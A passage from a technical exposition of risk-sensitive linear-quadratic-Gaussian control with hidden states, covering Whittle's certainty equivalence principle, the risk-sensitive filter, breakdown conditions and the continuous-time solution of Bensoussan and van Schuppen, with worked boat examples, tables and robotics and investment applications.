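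where $n$ is the dimension of $z$. The factor in front does not contain $a$. To compare different values of $a$, one can therefore drop the integral and keep the maximum.

This step needs both standing assumptions, Gaussian noise and a known model. Under non-Gaussian noise the exponent is not quadratic, so the curvature at the peak changes with $a$ and the factor in front no longer cancels. The maximum is then at best an approximation, which is useful when the noise is small. The same problem arises when the model is unknown, even with Gaussian noise. If an entry of $A$ were unknown, $D$ would contain the square of its product with an unknown state, so the exponent would have degree four.

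### The certainty equivalence principle

Suppose the controller has reached step $k$. It chooses $u_k$, receives $y_{k+1}$, chooses $u_{k+1}$, and so on until $u_{N-1}$. The states never become visible, so the innermost integral runs over the entire trajectory $x_0, \dots, x_N$, including the part already in the past. The Gaussian fact turns this integral into a maximum. The result is again the exponential of a quadratic function, now of the readings and controls, so the integral over the last reading becomes a maximum too. Repeating the argument back to step $k$ gives

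$$\min_{u_k} \max_{y_{k+1}} \min_{u_{k+1}} \cdots \max_{y_{N-1}} \min_{u_{N-1}} \max_{x_0,\dots,x_N} \mathcal S.$$

The order of the nested minimizations and maximizations does not matter. Written in terms of the noises, the stress is strictly convex in the controls, because $C$ is convex in them and $D$ does not contain them. For a quadratic function with this property, if the minimum over controls of the maximum over noises is finite, then swapping the two operations gives the same value at the same stationary point. One set of linear equations therefore determines all the undecided controls and unseen quantities together.

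Under the risk-sensitive certainty equivalence principle, the best current control comes from minimising the stress over all controls not yet chosen and maximising it over everything not yet observed. For negative $\mu$, the stress is minimised over both.

Future measurement errors enter the stress only through their penalty term, so maximizing the stress sets them to zero. The plan at step $k$ therefore treats all later measurements as exact, and the control problem from step $k$ onward takes the same form as the fully observed one.

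### A one-step example

Let $x$ be a hidden variable with mean 1 and variance 1. The controller chooses one number $u$, and the cost is $C = \tfrac12(x+u)^2 + \tfrac12u^2$. For example, $x$ could be a boat's offset, which the helmsman knows only roughly, and $u$ the one correction he has left.

The direct way is to compute the criterion and minimise it. For $\mu < 1$ a Gaussian integral gives

$$\rho_\mu(C) = \tfrac12 u^2 + \frac{(1+u)^2}{2(1-\mu)} - \frac{\log(1-\mu)}{2\mu}.$$

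The derivative in $u$ vanishes at $u = -1/(2-\mu)$. This is $-\tfrac12$ in the risk-neutral limit and $-\tfrac23$ at $\mu = 0.5$.

Whittle's way is to write down the stress at $\mu = 0.5$,

$$\mathcal S = \tfrac12(x+u)^2 + \tfrac12u^2 - (x-1)^2,$$

and look for its stationary point. The derivative in $x$ gives $x = u + 2$, and the derivative in $u$ gives $u = -x/2$. Together they give $x = \tfrac43$ and $u = -\tfrac23$, the same control.

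The controller therefore acts as if the offset were 4/3, although its mean is still 1. The number 4/3 is the mean of $x$ under the worst-case law $P^*$, which weights each outcome by $e^{\mu C}$. Correcting by 2/3 instead of 1/2 raises the average cost from 0.75 to 0.78 but lowers the criterion from 1.07 to 1.03.

### Past stress and future stress

The linear equations for the stationary point become large when there are many steps, but they are manageable because the past and the future interact only through the state $x_k$. If we fix $x_k$, the stress splits into two sums that we can optimise separately.

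The future stress $\mathcal F_k(x_k)$ consists of the costs from step $k$ onwards minus the penalty on future process noise. Since the plan treats later readings as exact, computing the future stress means solving Jacobson's fully observed game. The game's value is $\tfrac12 x_k^\top \Pi_k x_k$, where $\Pi_k$ comes from his backward recursion.

The past stress $\mathcal P_k(x_k)$ contains the costs already paid, minus the charges for the initial state, the past process noise and all measurement errors up to $y_k$. Maximising over the earlier states leaves a quadratic function of $x_k$,

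$$\mathcal P_k(x_k) = -\frac{1}{2\mu}(x_k - m_k)^\top \Omega_k^{-1} (x_k - m_k) + \text{const}.$$

The vector $m_k$ and the matrix $\Omega_k$ play the parts of the Kalman mean and covariance. Their update begins with a step that the Kalman filter lacks, which brings in the cost of the current state:

$$\tilde\Omega_k = (\Omega_k^{-1} - \mu Q)^{-1}, \qquad \tilde m_k = (I - \mu\Omega_k Q)^{-1} m_k.$$

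The filter then predicts from these adjusted values,

$$m_{k+1}^- = A\tilde m_k + Bu_k, \qquad \Omega_{k+1}^- = A\tilde\Omega_k A^\top + W,$$

and corrects the prediction with the reading $y_{k+1}$ exactly as the Kalman filter does, with $\Omega_{k+1}^-$ in place of $\Sigma_{k+1}^-$. The first correction, for $y_0$, starts from $m_0^-$ and $\Omega_0^-$. At $\mu = 0$ the extra step does nothing, and the recursion is the Kalman filter.

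The inverse covariance $\Omega_k^{-1}$ is often called the information matrix. A reading adds $H^\top V^{-1}H$ to it, and the cost of a step subtracts $\mu Q$. For positive $\mu$, the cost step therefore makes the filter less certain and moves its mean away from the target. As with the boat's two possible histories, this happens because histories that have already accumulated a high cost get more weight, and they tend to pass through states far from the target. For negative $\mu$, the cost step has exactly the effect of a fictitious reading $x_k = 0$ with error covariance $(|\mu|Q)^{-1}$, as if the risk-seeking controller had a second instrument that always showed the boat on the centreline.

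Collings, James and Moore (1996), in *An Information-State Approach to Risk-Sensitive Tracking Problems*, derived the same controller without using certainty equivalence. They computed the cost-weighted distribution of the state directly.

### Joining the two

One unknown remains, the present state. Setting the derivative of $\mathcal P_k + \mathcal F_k$ to zero gives $\Omega_k^{-1}(x_k - m_k) = \mu\Pi_k x_k$, so

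$$\check x_k = (I - \mu\Omega_k\Pi_k)^{-1} m_k, \qquad u_k = K_k \check x_k,$$

where $K_k$ is now Jacobson's gain. Whittle's name for $\check x_k$ is the minimum stress estimate. The name fits a risk-seeking controller, since for positive $\mu$ it is the state at which the total stress is greatest.

The one-step example fits this recipe if the state after the correction is $x_1 = x + u$, there is no process noise, and the cost weights are $Q = 0$ and $R = Q_1 = 1$. Then $\Pi_1 = 1$, and one backward step gives $\Pi_0 = \tfrac12$ and a gain of $-\tfrac12$. The filter mean and covariance are both 1. The acting estimate is $(1 - 0.5 \cdot \tfrac12)^{-1} = \tfrac43$ and the control is $-\tfrac23$, as before.

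The table below shows the values the recipe gives for the boat with the noisy receiver, far from both ends of the voyage. The acting estimate and the correction are per metre of the filter mean $m_k$, and the last two columns are per step.

| $\mu$ | Acting estimate | Correction | Variance of the offset | Average cost | Exponential criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 3.92 | 2.01 | 0.46 |
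| 0 | 1 | 0.62 | 1.79 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| 0.2 | 1.28 | 0.93 | 1.62 | 1.27 | 1.98 |
| 0.3 | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.69 | 1.67 | 5.35 |

Caution raises the average cost more when the state is hidden. At $\mu = 0.2$ the increase is 14%, compared with 2% for a helmsman who sees the offset. At $\mu = 0.3$ the boat strays further than at 0.2, because much of each correction responds to receiver error. The correction is 1.22 metres per metre of $m_k$, but $m_k$ is not the conditional mean. The filter's prediction starts from $\tilde m_k = 1.24\,m_k$, so the correction cancels almost all of the predicted offset without overshooting it.

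The LQG policy has the lowest average cost, but on long voyages its exponential criterion is infinite for every $\mu$ above about 0.146. Above that value, a steady current combined with a steady receiver error adds more to the cost than the penalty for its improbability subtracts. At $\mu = 0.2$, Whittle's policy still has a finite criterion of 1.98 per step.

The split also saves computation. Jordana, Hammoud and colleagues (2022), in *Stagewise Newton Method for Dynamic Game Control with Imperfect State Observation*, point out that solving the stationarity equations naively takes time that grows with the cube of the horizon, while one forward recursion, one backward recursion and the coupling together take time proportional to the horizon. They repeat these passes around an improving trajectory for nonlinear problems, but the linear problem needs only one round, which reproduces Whittle's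 solution.

### The coupling on robots

Roboticists have applied Whittle's method to nonlinear robots by linearising the dynamics around a planned motion. Hammoud and colleagues use the full method, including the subtraction of $\mu Q$ in the filter. They simulated a one-legged hopping robot 1,000 times with each of three controllers. The largest standard deviation of the accumulated cost was 0.035 for the risk-averse controller, 0.132 for a risk-neutral planner with an extended Kalman filter, and 0.129 for a risk-seeking controller. The risk-averse plan set a jump height above the target, and the average jump was close to the target, while the risk-neutral average fell short.

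Jordana, Meduri and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-Sensitive Extended Kalman Filter*, keep only the coupling. They run an ordinary extended Kalman filter, then shift its estimate towards states with a higher future cost. The shift grows with the uncertainty of the estimate in the directions that matter for the cost. In one simulated flight, a 2 kg drone carried a 3 kg load for the first half of its path, and the filter had to estimate the mass from position and tilt. The shifted estimate spiked whenever the load changed, so the drone reacted sooner. The mean squared tracking error fell from 0.0024 to 0.0011, and the average cost fell by 35%.

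Those improvements are for $\mu = 0.004$ and one scenario, in which the drone's mass changed abruptly but the filter modelled the change as Gaussian drift. They suggest that the coupling helps when the filter makes a brief error that greatly increases the control cost. They do not show that the approximation is close to the optimal risk-sensitive controller, which nobody can compute for this drone.

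### Breakdown

For positive $\mu$, the criterion has a finite minimum exactly when all eigenvalues of $\mu\Omega_k^-\Pi_k$ are below 1 at every step from 0 to $N$, where $\Omega_k^-$ is the predicted covariance before the measurement at step $k$.

To see that the condition is necessary, suppose the controller could observe the exact state from step $k$ onwards. The remaining cost would then contribute the factor $\exp(\tfrac\mu2 x_k^\top\Pi_k x_k)$. The past costs and readings give $x_k$ a Gaussian weight with covariance $\Omega_k^-$. If an eigenvalue of $\mu\Omega_k^-\Pi_k$ reaches 1, the factor grows at least as fast as the weight falls in some direction, and the average is infinite. A controller that never observes the exact state cannot do better, so the average is infinite under every policy.

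The predicted covariance is never smaller than the process noise $W$, because the prediction step adds $W$. The condition is therefore at least as strict as Jacobson's, which involves only $W$ and $\Pi_k$. For the boat, the largest $\mu$ that works for voyages of every length drops from 0.5 to about 0.31 when the helmsman must rely on the receiver.

The condition must also be checked at the last step. In the one-step example, the condition at step 0 is $\mu \cdot 1 \cdot \tfrac12 < 1$, which holds for $\mu < 2$. At step 1 it is $\mu \cdot 1 \cdot 1 < 1$, and the criterion is infinite for every control once $\mu \ge 1$. The recipe still produces numbers for $\mu$ between 1 and 2, such as an acting estimate of 4 and a control of −2 at $\mu = 1.5$.

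Exchanging the minimum and maximum causes this. If the opponent moves first and the controller responds, the controller knows $x$ and can limit the damage, so the value stays finite up to $\mu = 2$. In the real problem the controller must act without knowing $x$, and the value stays finite only up to $\mu = 1$. The exchange is valid only when the original order gives a finite value.

*Risk Sensitive Utility*, a set of lecture notes that draws on *Risk Sensitivity, a Strangely Pervasive Concept* (Whittle, 2002), makes this mistake in a problem with the same arithmetic. The notes place the breakdown where the control becomes infinite, which is the larger of the two limits. They call it a neurotic breakdown, in which the decision maker's pessimism overrides any reassurance from the known statistics. The mistake is easy to make because, in the one-step example, the control tends to −1 as $\mu$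 approaches the true limit and only the criterion diverges.

Shaiju and Petersen (2008), in *Formulas for Discrete Time LQR, LQG, LEQG and Minimax LQG Optimal Control*, treat a more general model where the cost may contain products of state and control and the two noises may be correlated. At every step, they require $\Pi_{k+1}^{-1} - \mu W$ and $\Omega_k^{-1} - \mu Q$ to be positive definite and the eigenvalues of $\Omega_k\Pi_k$ to be below $1/\mu$. The control at step $k$ in their model uses readings of earlier states only, so their $\Omega_k$ is a predicted covariance. If the cost has no products of state and control, the eigenvalue condition implies the other two.

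It does not when the cost has product terms. Expanding the one-step cost into $\tfrac12x^2 + xu + u^2$ puts the whole problem into step 0, where the eigenvalue condition gives only $\mu < 2$. The requirement on $\Omega_k^{-1} - \mu Q$, with $Q = 1$, gives the correct limit. Their companion paper, *A Formula for the Optimal Cost in the General Discrete-Time LEQG Problem*, derives the minimum value of the criterion as well as the controller. This value contains logarithms of determinants, which come from the factors that the Gaussian fact lets a designer ignore when choosing the control. The designer needs these terms to compare two sensors or two values of $\mu$.

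### The risk-seeking case

For negative $\mu$ the stress is $C + D/|\mu|$, which is convex in all its variables, so the game becomes a single minimisation, as in Jacobson's cooperative version. No breakdown can occur if the cost is nonnegative, because $e^{\mu C}$ then never exceeds 1. If the cost function contains quadratic rewards, the criterion can diverge in the favourable direction, which *Risk Sensitive Utility* calls euphoria.

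In the one-step example, $\mu = -1$ gives an acting estimate of 2/3 and a control of $-\tfrac13$. As $\mu$ falls further, both tend to zero, and the controller leaves the offset to correct itself. The table shows that at $\mu = -1$ this optimism more than doubles the variance of the boat's offset and raises the average cost by 79% compared with LQG.

### In what sense estimation and control separate

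The filter recursion for $\Omega_k$ and the backward recursion for $\Pi_k$ do not depend on each other, so one can run both in advance, in either order, and store the gains and coupling matrices. During operation, the controller updates $m_k$, a vector of the same size as the state, and multiplies it by the stored matrices to get the control. Hammoud and colleagues note that the solution Speyer, Deyst and Jacobson found in 1974 grows with the history of the observations, so the fixed size of $m_k$ was an improvement.

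Unlike in LQG, the two designs are still not independent. The filter depends on the cost weight $Q$, the control gain depends on the noise covariance $W$, and the coupling matrix depends on the results of both recursions. If the boat at $\mu = 0.1$ is given a receiver whose error variance is 4 instead of 1, Jacobson's gain stays at −0.67, because the backward recursion does not involve the receiver. But the correction per metre of $m_k$ rises from 0.74 to 0.94, because the coupling magnifies a less certain estimate more. An LQG helmsman would correct by 62% of the Kalman estimate with either receiver.

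So certainty equivalence holds in the sense that the full-information control takes a single estimate as input. Separation holds only in a weaker sense, in which two recursions run independently and are then coupled. *On the Separation of Estimation and Control in Risk-Sensitive Investment Problems* (2023) uses the term "separation in a wider sense" for a related weak property, that a finite number of parameters describe the filter's distribution. Whittle's $m_k$ and $\Omega_k$ are such parameters.

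### The principle without the recursions

Whittle returned to the subject in 1986 with *The risk-sensitive certainty equivalence principle*, which makes the principle itself the main theorem, for linear dynamics, linear observations, Gaussian noise and the exponential of a quadratic cost. Stating the principle separately from the recursions is useful because deriving it requires only that the stress be quadratic, while splitting the stress into past and future parts also requires a state $x_k$ that carries everything the past and the future have in common. The principle therefore holds as it stands for a system with delays or with noise that is correlated over time, and one needs to enlarge the state only to get the recursions. Whittle's 1990 book, *Risk-sensitive Optimal Control*, states the principle first and then treats the case with a state.

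Also in 1986, Whittle and J. Kuhn published a Hamiltonian formulation of the same problem. It solves for the stationary point with Lagrange multipliers, as in classical mechanics, and avoids the Riccati recursions. Attach a multiplier $\lambda_{j+1}$ to each equation $x_{j+1} = Ax_j + Bu_j + w_j$. For the steps still to come, setting the derivatives of the stress to zero gives

$$u_j = -R^{-1}B^\top\lambda_{j+1}, \qquad w_j = \mu W\lambda_{j+1}, \qquad \lambda_j = Qx_j + A^\top\lambda_{j+1}, \qquad \lambda_N = Q_N x_N.$$

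The multiplier is thus the usual marginal cost, and multiplying it by $\mu W$ also gives the noise forecast for step $j$. This forecast, which is zero in LQG, is the push that the imagined opponent would choose. It points in the direction in which the cost rises fastest, scaled by how much noise the system has in that direction. Jordana and colleagues obtain the same relation in their recursion, where the predicted disturbance is $\mu$ times the noise covariance times the gradient of the future stress.

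For the steps already past, the controls are known, and each reading adds a term:

$$\lambda_j = Qx_j + A^\top\lambda_{j+1} + \frac1\mu H^\top V^{-1}(y_j - Hx_j).$$

In these steps $\mu W\lambda_{j+1}$ estimates the noise that has already occurred. As $\mu$ tends to zero, it becomes the ordinary least-squares estimate of that noise, and the forecast of future noise goes to zero. This limit recovers LQG control.

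The two sets of equations must give the same $\lambda_k$ at the present step. The equations for the future give $\lambda_k = \Pi_k x_k$, and those for the past give $\lambda_k = \tfrac1\mu\Omega_k^{-1}(x_k - m_k)$. Equating the two yields the minimum stress estimate. The coupling matrix therefore comes from requiring that the marginal cost of the present state be the same whether computed from the past or the future.

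## The exact continuous-time solution for linear systems

Whittle's derivation works in discrete time and replaces integrals with maxima. Bensoussan and van Schuppen solved the continuous-time problem by changing the probability measure, which keeps every integral exact. They arrived at the same controller as Whittle in a different form, but drew the opposite conclusion about separation.

### Two special cases

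The 1974 discrete-time controller of Speyer and colleagues re-estimates the whole past trajectory from all the readings so far, then applies a gain matrix that contains the error covariance of that estimate. At step 100 of a voyage, the matrix acts on 101 estimated states.

They found two cases where the controller needs less information. If only the final state carries a cost, the control is linear in the current Kalman estimate, with a gain that depends on the estimate's error covariance. Whittle's formulas give the same result, because with $Q = 0$ the extra step in his filter has no effect and only the coupling remains. If every state carries a cost but there is no process noise, the controller needs the Kalman estimate and one other vector that depends on the path.

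Kumar and van Schuppen (1981), in *On the optimal control of stochastic systems with an exponential-of-integral performance index*, solved the continuous-time case without process noise. Their extra vector is a weighted integral of all past controls. Such a vector arises from the past cost. Without process noise, the state at time $s$ is $\Phi_s x_0 + d_s$, where $\Phi_s$ is a known matrix and $d_s$ is the effect of the controls up to $s$. The past cost then contains $x_0^\top \int \Phi_s^\top Q d_s\,ds$, which is linear in the unknown $x_0$ and has a coefficient made of past controls.

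But the readings also contribute a term linear in $x_0$, and the controller needs only a weighted sum of the two coefficients, so a single vector of the same dimension as the state is enough. With process noise, the unknown is a whole path instead of one vector, and this shortcut is much harder to see, which may explain the old belief that the general problem had no finite-dimensional controller.

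### Making the measurements pure noise

In continuous time the model is

$$dx = (Ax + Bu)\,dt + dw, \qquad dy = Hx\,dt + dv.$$

Here $w$ and $v$ are independent Brownian motions, the continuous-time version of a random walk with Gaussian steps, with covariances $W$ and $V$ per unit of time. The initial state is Gaussian and independent of both. The controller sees the path of $y$ up to the present. The cost is

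$$C = \tfrac12 x_T^\top Q_T x_T + \tfrac12 \int_0^T \left(x^\top Q x + u^\top R u\right) dt.$$

Readers of the original should note that Bensoussan and van Schuppen write $F$ for $A$, $N$ for $R$ and $R$ for $V$.

The derivation starts from a reference measure, an artificial probability law under which $y$ is a Brownian motion with covariance $V$, independent of the initial state and the process noise. To return to the true law, one multiplies by the likelihood ratio of the two. Over a short time $dt$, the log-likelihood of the increment $dy$ is $-\tfrac12(dy - Hx\,dt)^\top V^{-1}(dy - Hx\,dt)/dt$ if the state is $x$, and the same expression without $Hx\,dt$ under the reference measure. Subtracting the second from the first and adding up over time gives

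$$\Lambda = \exp\left(\int_0^T x^\top H^\top V^{-1} dy - \tfrac12 \int_0^T x^\top H^\top V^{-1} H x\, dt\right).$$

The true average of $e^{\mu C}$ is then the average of $\Lambda e^{\mu C}$ under the reference measure.

This step assumes Gaussian measurement noise and known matrices $H$ and $V$, but it would also work for nonlinear dynamics. Assuming that $V$ is known is a mild assumption in continuous time, because the roughness of the measured path determines it exactly. For the same reason, $V$ must not depend on the state. Lleo and Runggaldier, in *On the Separation of Estimation and Control in Risk-Sensitive Investment Problems*, point out that such a dependence would amount to a noiseless measurement of the state.

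$\Lambda$ must also have mean one to be a likelihood ratio. Bensoussan and van Schuppen guarantee this by admitting only controls for which $\exp(c\int |u|^2 dt)$ has a finite mean for some $c > 0$, where $c$ may depend on the control. Linear feedback satisfies this condition but not the stricter one that Kataoka and colleagues impose.

### Folding the cost into the filter

The exponent of $\Lambda$ is quadratic in $x$, and so is $\mu C$. Multiplying the two exponentials gives

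$$\Lambda e^{\mu C} = \exp\left(\int x^\top H^\top V^{-1} dy - \tfrac12 \int x^\top \left(H^\top V^{-1} H - \mu Q\right) x\,dt + \tfrac\mu2 \int u^\top R u\,dt + \tfrac\mu2 x_T^\top Q_T x_T\right).$$

The state cost combines with the sensor's precision, as in the information matrix of Whittle's filter. They can be combined because the exponential turns the sum of costs into a product, which can be multiplied into the likelihood, and because the cost is quadratic, like the exponent of a Gaussian.

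Now hold the readings and controls fixed, and average over the initial state and the process noise. Leaving out the final cost for the moment, this gives every possible current state $x$ a weight. The weight is a Gaussian density in $x$ with mean $r$ and covariance $P$, multiplied by a number that depends on the data. The mean and covariance obey

$$dr = (Ar + Bu + \mu P Q r)\,dt + P H^\top V^{-1}(dy - Hr\,dt),$$

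$$\dot P = AP + PA^\top + W - P\left(H^\top V^{-1}H - \mu Q\right)P.$$

They are the continuous-time counterparts of Whittle's $m_k$ and $\Omega_k$. Here $P$ is a covariance and is unrelated to the cost matrix $P_k$ of the LQG problem. When $\mu = 0$ or $Q = 0$, the equations are the continuous-time Kalman filter. As in Whittle's derivation, the Gaussian form needs linear dynamics, Gaussian process noise and known coefficients.

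$r$ generally differs from the conditional mean of the state. Suppose the boat starts at a known offset of 1 metre, the receiver fails, and the helmsman does not steer. With $A = 0$, $Q = W = 1$ and $\mu = 0.3$, the conditional mean after one unit of time is still 1. The equation for $r$ reduces to $\dot r = \mu P r$, so $r = 1/\cos(\sqrt\mu\,t)$, which is 1.17 at $t = 1$. The difference comes from the extra weight on costly paths. At that time $P$ is 1.11, while the true variance is 1.

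The number multiplying the Gaussian density is

$$\exp\left(\int r^\top H^\top V^{-1} dy - \tfrac12 \int r^\top H^\top V^{-1} H r\,dt + \tfrac\mu2 \int \left(r^\top Q r + u^\top R u + \mathrm{tr}(PQ)\right)dt\right).$$

This is the original expression with $r$ in place of $x$, apart from the trace term, which no control can change.

To prove that the replacement is exact, Bensoussan and van Schuppen define $p(x,t)$ as the average, for fixed readings and controls, of all the factors still to come, including the final cost, when the state at time $t$ is $x$. After a correction that removes the jagged $dy$ terms from the weight's equation, the integral over $x$ of $p$ times the weight does not change with $t$. At time 0 this integral equals the original average, and at time $T$ it depends only on $r$, $P$ and the controls. Because everything is quadratic, they can solve for $p$ explicitly. The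 correction requires $V^{-1}H$ to be differentiable in time, but the final formula does not contain the derivative, so an approximation argument removes this requirement.

### The control

The first two terms in the last exponent have the form of a likelihood ratio. Using them for a second change of probability law turns $d\nu = dy - Hr\,dt$ into the increment of a Brownian motion with covariance $V$. The controller then faces a state $r$ that it can compute exactly, driven by noise with covariance $PH^\top V^{-1}HP$ per unit of time. The cost is quadratic in $r$ and $u$, and it is still inside an exponential. This is Jacobson's fully observed problem for a different system, and its solution is

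$$u = -R^{-1}B^\top S r,$$

$$-\dot S = Q + (A + \mu PQ)^\top S + S(A + \mu PQ) - S\left(BR^{-1}B^\top - \mu P H^\top V^{-1} H P\right) S,$$

with $S(T) = Q_T(I - \mu P(T) Q_T)^{-1}$. The smallest value of the criterion, starting from $r_0$ at time 0, is

$$\tfrac12 r_0^\top S(0) r_0 + \tfrac12 \int_0^T \mathrm{tr}\left(PQ + SPH^\top V^{-1}HP\right)dt - \frac{1}{2\mu}\log\det\left(I - \mu P(T)Q_T\right).$$

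Bensoussan and van Schuppen also prove that their control remains optimal as data arrive. At every moment, given the data so far, no other way of continuing gives a lower conditional average of $\mu e^{\mu C}$. The factor $\mu$ makes the statement cover risk-seeking controllers too. A control that is optimal at time 0 may not have this property, and they cite a counterexample in Kumar and van Schuppen's paper.

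### When the solution exists

Their theorem rests on several assumptions besides the admissibility of the controls:

- $H^\top V^{-1}H - \mu Q$ has no negative eigenvalue, which guarantees that the equation for $P$ has a solution.
- $P$ stays bounded away from zero.
- $P^{-1} - \mu Q_T$ is positive definite, so that the average over the final state is finite.
- The backward equations, for $p$ and for $S$, have solutions over the whole run.
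- The resulting linear control is itself admissible.

The first assumption is stronger than necessary. For example, a boat's state might include its sideways speed, while its receiver reports only position and the cost penalises both. Speed adds nothing to $H^\top V^{-1}H$ but a positive amount to $\mu Q$, so the assumption fails for every positive $\mu$. The equation for $P$ still has a solution over any given run if $\mu$ is small enough.

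The assumption on $S$ is the one that matters most. It corresponds to the condition in Whittle's problem that every eigenvalue of $\mu P\Pi$ stay below 1, where $\Pi$ is now the solution of Jacobson's equation in continuous time,

$$-\dot\Pi = Q + A^\top\Pi + \Pi A - \Pi\left(BR^{-1}B^\top - \mu W\right)\Pi, \qquad \Pi(T) = Q_T.$$

The matrices $S$ and $\Pi$ also settle the disagreement about separation.

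### One controller, two verdicts

Bensoussan and van Schuppen say that the separation property fails in general, because the filter's $r$ and covariance $P$ depend on the state cost $Q$, and the equation for the control matrix $S$ contains $P$. Whittle, whose two recursions can be computed independently, says that a version of separation holds.

The link between them is

$$S = \Pi\,(I - \mu P \Pi)^{-1}.$$

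To check it, suppose that $\Pi$ is invertible, so that the formula becomes $S^{-1} = \Pi^{-1} - \mu P$. Jacobson's equation gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\Pi^{-1} = \Pi^{-1}Q\Pi^{-1} + \Pi^{-1}A^\top + A\Pi^{-1} - BR^{-1}B^\top + \mu W.$$

The equation for $P$, multiplied by $\mu$, also contains $\mu W$, so the process noise cancels in the difference. Substituting $\Pi^{-1} = S^{-1} + \mu P$ in what remains gives exactly the equation for $S$, and the values at time $T$ agree as well. Hence

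$$-R^{-1}B^\top S r = -R^{-1}B^\top \Pi\,(I - \mu P\Pi)^{-1} r.$$

The right-hand side is Jacobson's gain applied to the minimum stress estimate, which is Whittle's rule. Shaiju and Petersen found the same relation in discrete time by starting from the counterpart of $S$. Their dynamic programming argument gave a long recursion for it, which the substitution reduced to Jacobson's recursion.

The controller is therefore the same in both treatments. The verdicts differ because Whittle keeps the coupling as a separate factor, while Bensoussan and van Schuppen build it into the gain. Whittle's form is more convenient for comparing sensors, because a new sensor does not change $\Pi$, whereas $S$ must be recomputed backward from the final time. Neither form gives separation in the full LQG sense.

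Speyer and colleagues concluded that separation holds but certainty equivalence does not, which also fits the form of their controller. The controller acts on the smoothed history of the state, which a designer can estimate without knowing the cost, and its gain depends on the error covariances.

Bensoussan (1992) adds in *Optimal control of linear stochastic systems with an exponential-of-integral performance index* that, although the separation principle does not hold, the computation is as simple as if it did.

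### A scalar example

Take a scalar state with zero drift, $A = 0$, and set all the other coefficients to 1. Far from both ends of a long run, the equations for $\Pi$ and $P$ both reduce to $1 - (1-\mu)z^2 = 0$, so

$$\Pi = P = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\mu}}, \qquad \mu P\Pi = \frac{\mu}{1-\mu}, \qquad S = \frac{\sqrt{1-\mu}}{1-2\mu}.$$

When the controller observes the state directly, the long-run problem has a steady solution for every $\mu$ below 1. If the measurements are instead as noisy as the process, the product $\mu P\Pi$ must also stay below 1, which limits $\mu$ to values below 1/2 and so halves the allowed range of risk aversion.

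The table gives the gains and the long-run behaviour of the optimal controller with noisy measurements. The average cost is per unit of time.

| $\mu$ | Gain when the state is seen, $\Pi$ | Gain on $r$, $S$ | Variance of the state | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.71 | 0.47 | 3.18 | 1.65 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.05 | 1.19 | 1.38 | 1.02 |
| 0.3 | 1.20 | 2.09 | 1.18 | 1.34 |
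| 0.45 | 1.35 | 7.42 | 1.08 | 3.91 |

At $\mu = 0.3$ the gain on $r$ is about 2.09, compared with 1 for the risk-neutral controller. Jacobson's gain accounts only for the increase from 1 to 1.20, and the coupling multiplies that by 1.75. Near the limit, the controller uses a very large control effort for a modest improvement in steadiness. At $\mu = 0.45$ the variance is 28% lower than under LQG, but the average cost is almost four times as high.

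In this example the minimum of the exponential criterion per unit of time happens to equal $S$, so it is 2.09 at $\mu = 0.3$ and goes to infinity as $\mu$ approaches 1/2. With the LQG controller, the criterion on long runs is already infinite for $\mu$ above 0.17.

When $\mu$ is above 1/2, a short run may still have a solution. Suppose the initial state is known exactly and the final state carries no cost. Then $P$ grows from zero at the start, $\Pi$ grows from zero backward from the end, and their product is largest halfway through. For $\mu = 0.6$, $\mu P\Pi$ reaches 1 at the midpoint if the run lasts about 3.6 units of time. On any longer run, the criterion is infinite under every policy. If the controller observes the state, a solution exists at $\mu = 0.6$ for runs of any length.

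### Shorter derivations

Later authors found quicker ways to derive the same controller. Pan and Başar (1996), in *Model simplification and optimal control of stochastic singularly perturbed systems*, studied systems in which some parts move much faster than others. Splitting such a system into a slow and a fast problem creates correlation between process and measurement noise even when the original system has none, so they needed a solution that allows correlated noises and products of state and control in the cost. They obtained it more directly than Bensoussan and van Schuppen had. Shaiju and Petersen credit them with an elegant expression for the optimal cost, which later work used to bound the cost of systems with uncertain models. *On the application of minimum principle for solving partially observable risk-sensitive control* (1996) obtained the linear controller from a stochastic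 version of Pontryagin's minimum principle. That method does not assume certainty equivalence, so in principle it also applies to nonlinear systems.

The shortest argument is probably that of Duncan and Pasik-Duncan (2014), in *Some Results on Optimal Control for a Partially Observed Linear Stochastic System*. They take the filter for $r$ as given, set the final cost to zero, and apply Itô's formula, the chain rule for functions of Brownian motion, to $\tfrac12 r^\top S r$. Completing the square in $u$ turns the exponent into

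$$\tfrac\mu2 r_0^\top S(0) r_0 + \tfrac\mu2 \int \left\| u + R^{-1}B^\top S r \right\|_R^2 dt + \tfrac\mu2\int \mathrm{tr}(SPH^\top V^{-1}HP)\,dt + \log M,$$

$$\log M = \mu\int r^\top S P H^\top V^{-1} d\nu - \tfrac{\mu^2}{2}\int r^\top S P H^\top V^{-1} H P S r\,dt,$$

where $\|z\|_R^2$ means $z^\top R z$. The factor $M$ is another likelihood ratio. A further change of law absorbs it, and the only remaining term that a control can affect is the square, which $u = -R^{-1}B^\top S r$ makes zero. The calculation also explains the extra quadratic term in the equation for $S$. It is there to supply the second integral in $\log M$, without which $M$ would not average to one.

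Two details in the paper need correcting, though neither affects the result. The printed equation for $P$ has the process noise inside the quadratic term, which would keep $P$ at zero forever, since it starts there in the paper's model. The paper also treats $\nu$ as a Brownian motion without specifying the law. Under the true law, $\nu$ has a drift equal to $H$ times the difference between the conditional mean and $r$, and it is a Brownian motion only after the change of law described above.

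Their assumptions are also narrower than they need to be. They require $BR^{-1}B^\top - \mu PH^\top V^{-1}HP$ to be positive definite throughout. In the scalar example, this is exactly the condition $\mu < 1/2$. When $\mu > 0$ and the state has several components, the control must act directly on every one of them, which excludes a boat whose rudder changes only the speed. They suggest that the method may extend to fractional Brownian motion, whose increments are correlated over time, but the noise would still have to be Gaussian.

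### Investors who can see their past cost

In some investment problems the controller knows the cost accumulated so far, and an ordinary filter is enough. Lleo and Runggaldier consider an investor who divides wealth among assets whose expected returns depend on hidden factors, such as the state of the economy. The cost inside the exponential criterion is minus the logarithm of the final return relative to a benchmark. The investor sees the prices, so always knows the return so far. The exponential of the past cost is then a known factor, and the filter doesn't need to give any history extra weight.

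Lleo and Runggaldier prove that, if a finite number of parameters describe the conditional distribution of the factors, the original problem is equivalent to one in which the conditional averages of the expected returns replace the true ones. They stress that trading does not affect what the investor observes. That alone cannot explain the equivalence, because in the linear model above the controller can subtract its own influence from the readings and the cost still enters the filter. The equivalence seems to depend on the investor being able to observe past returns.

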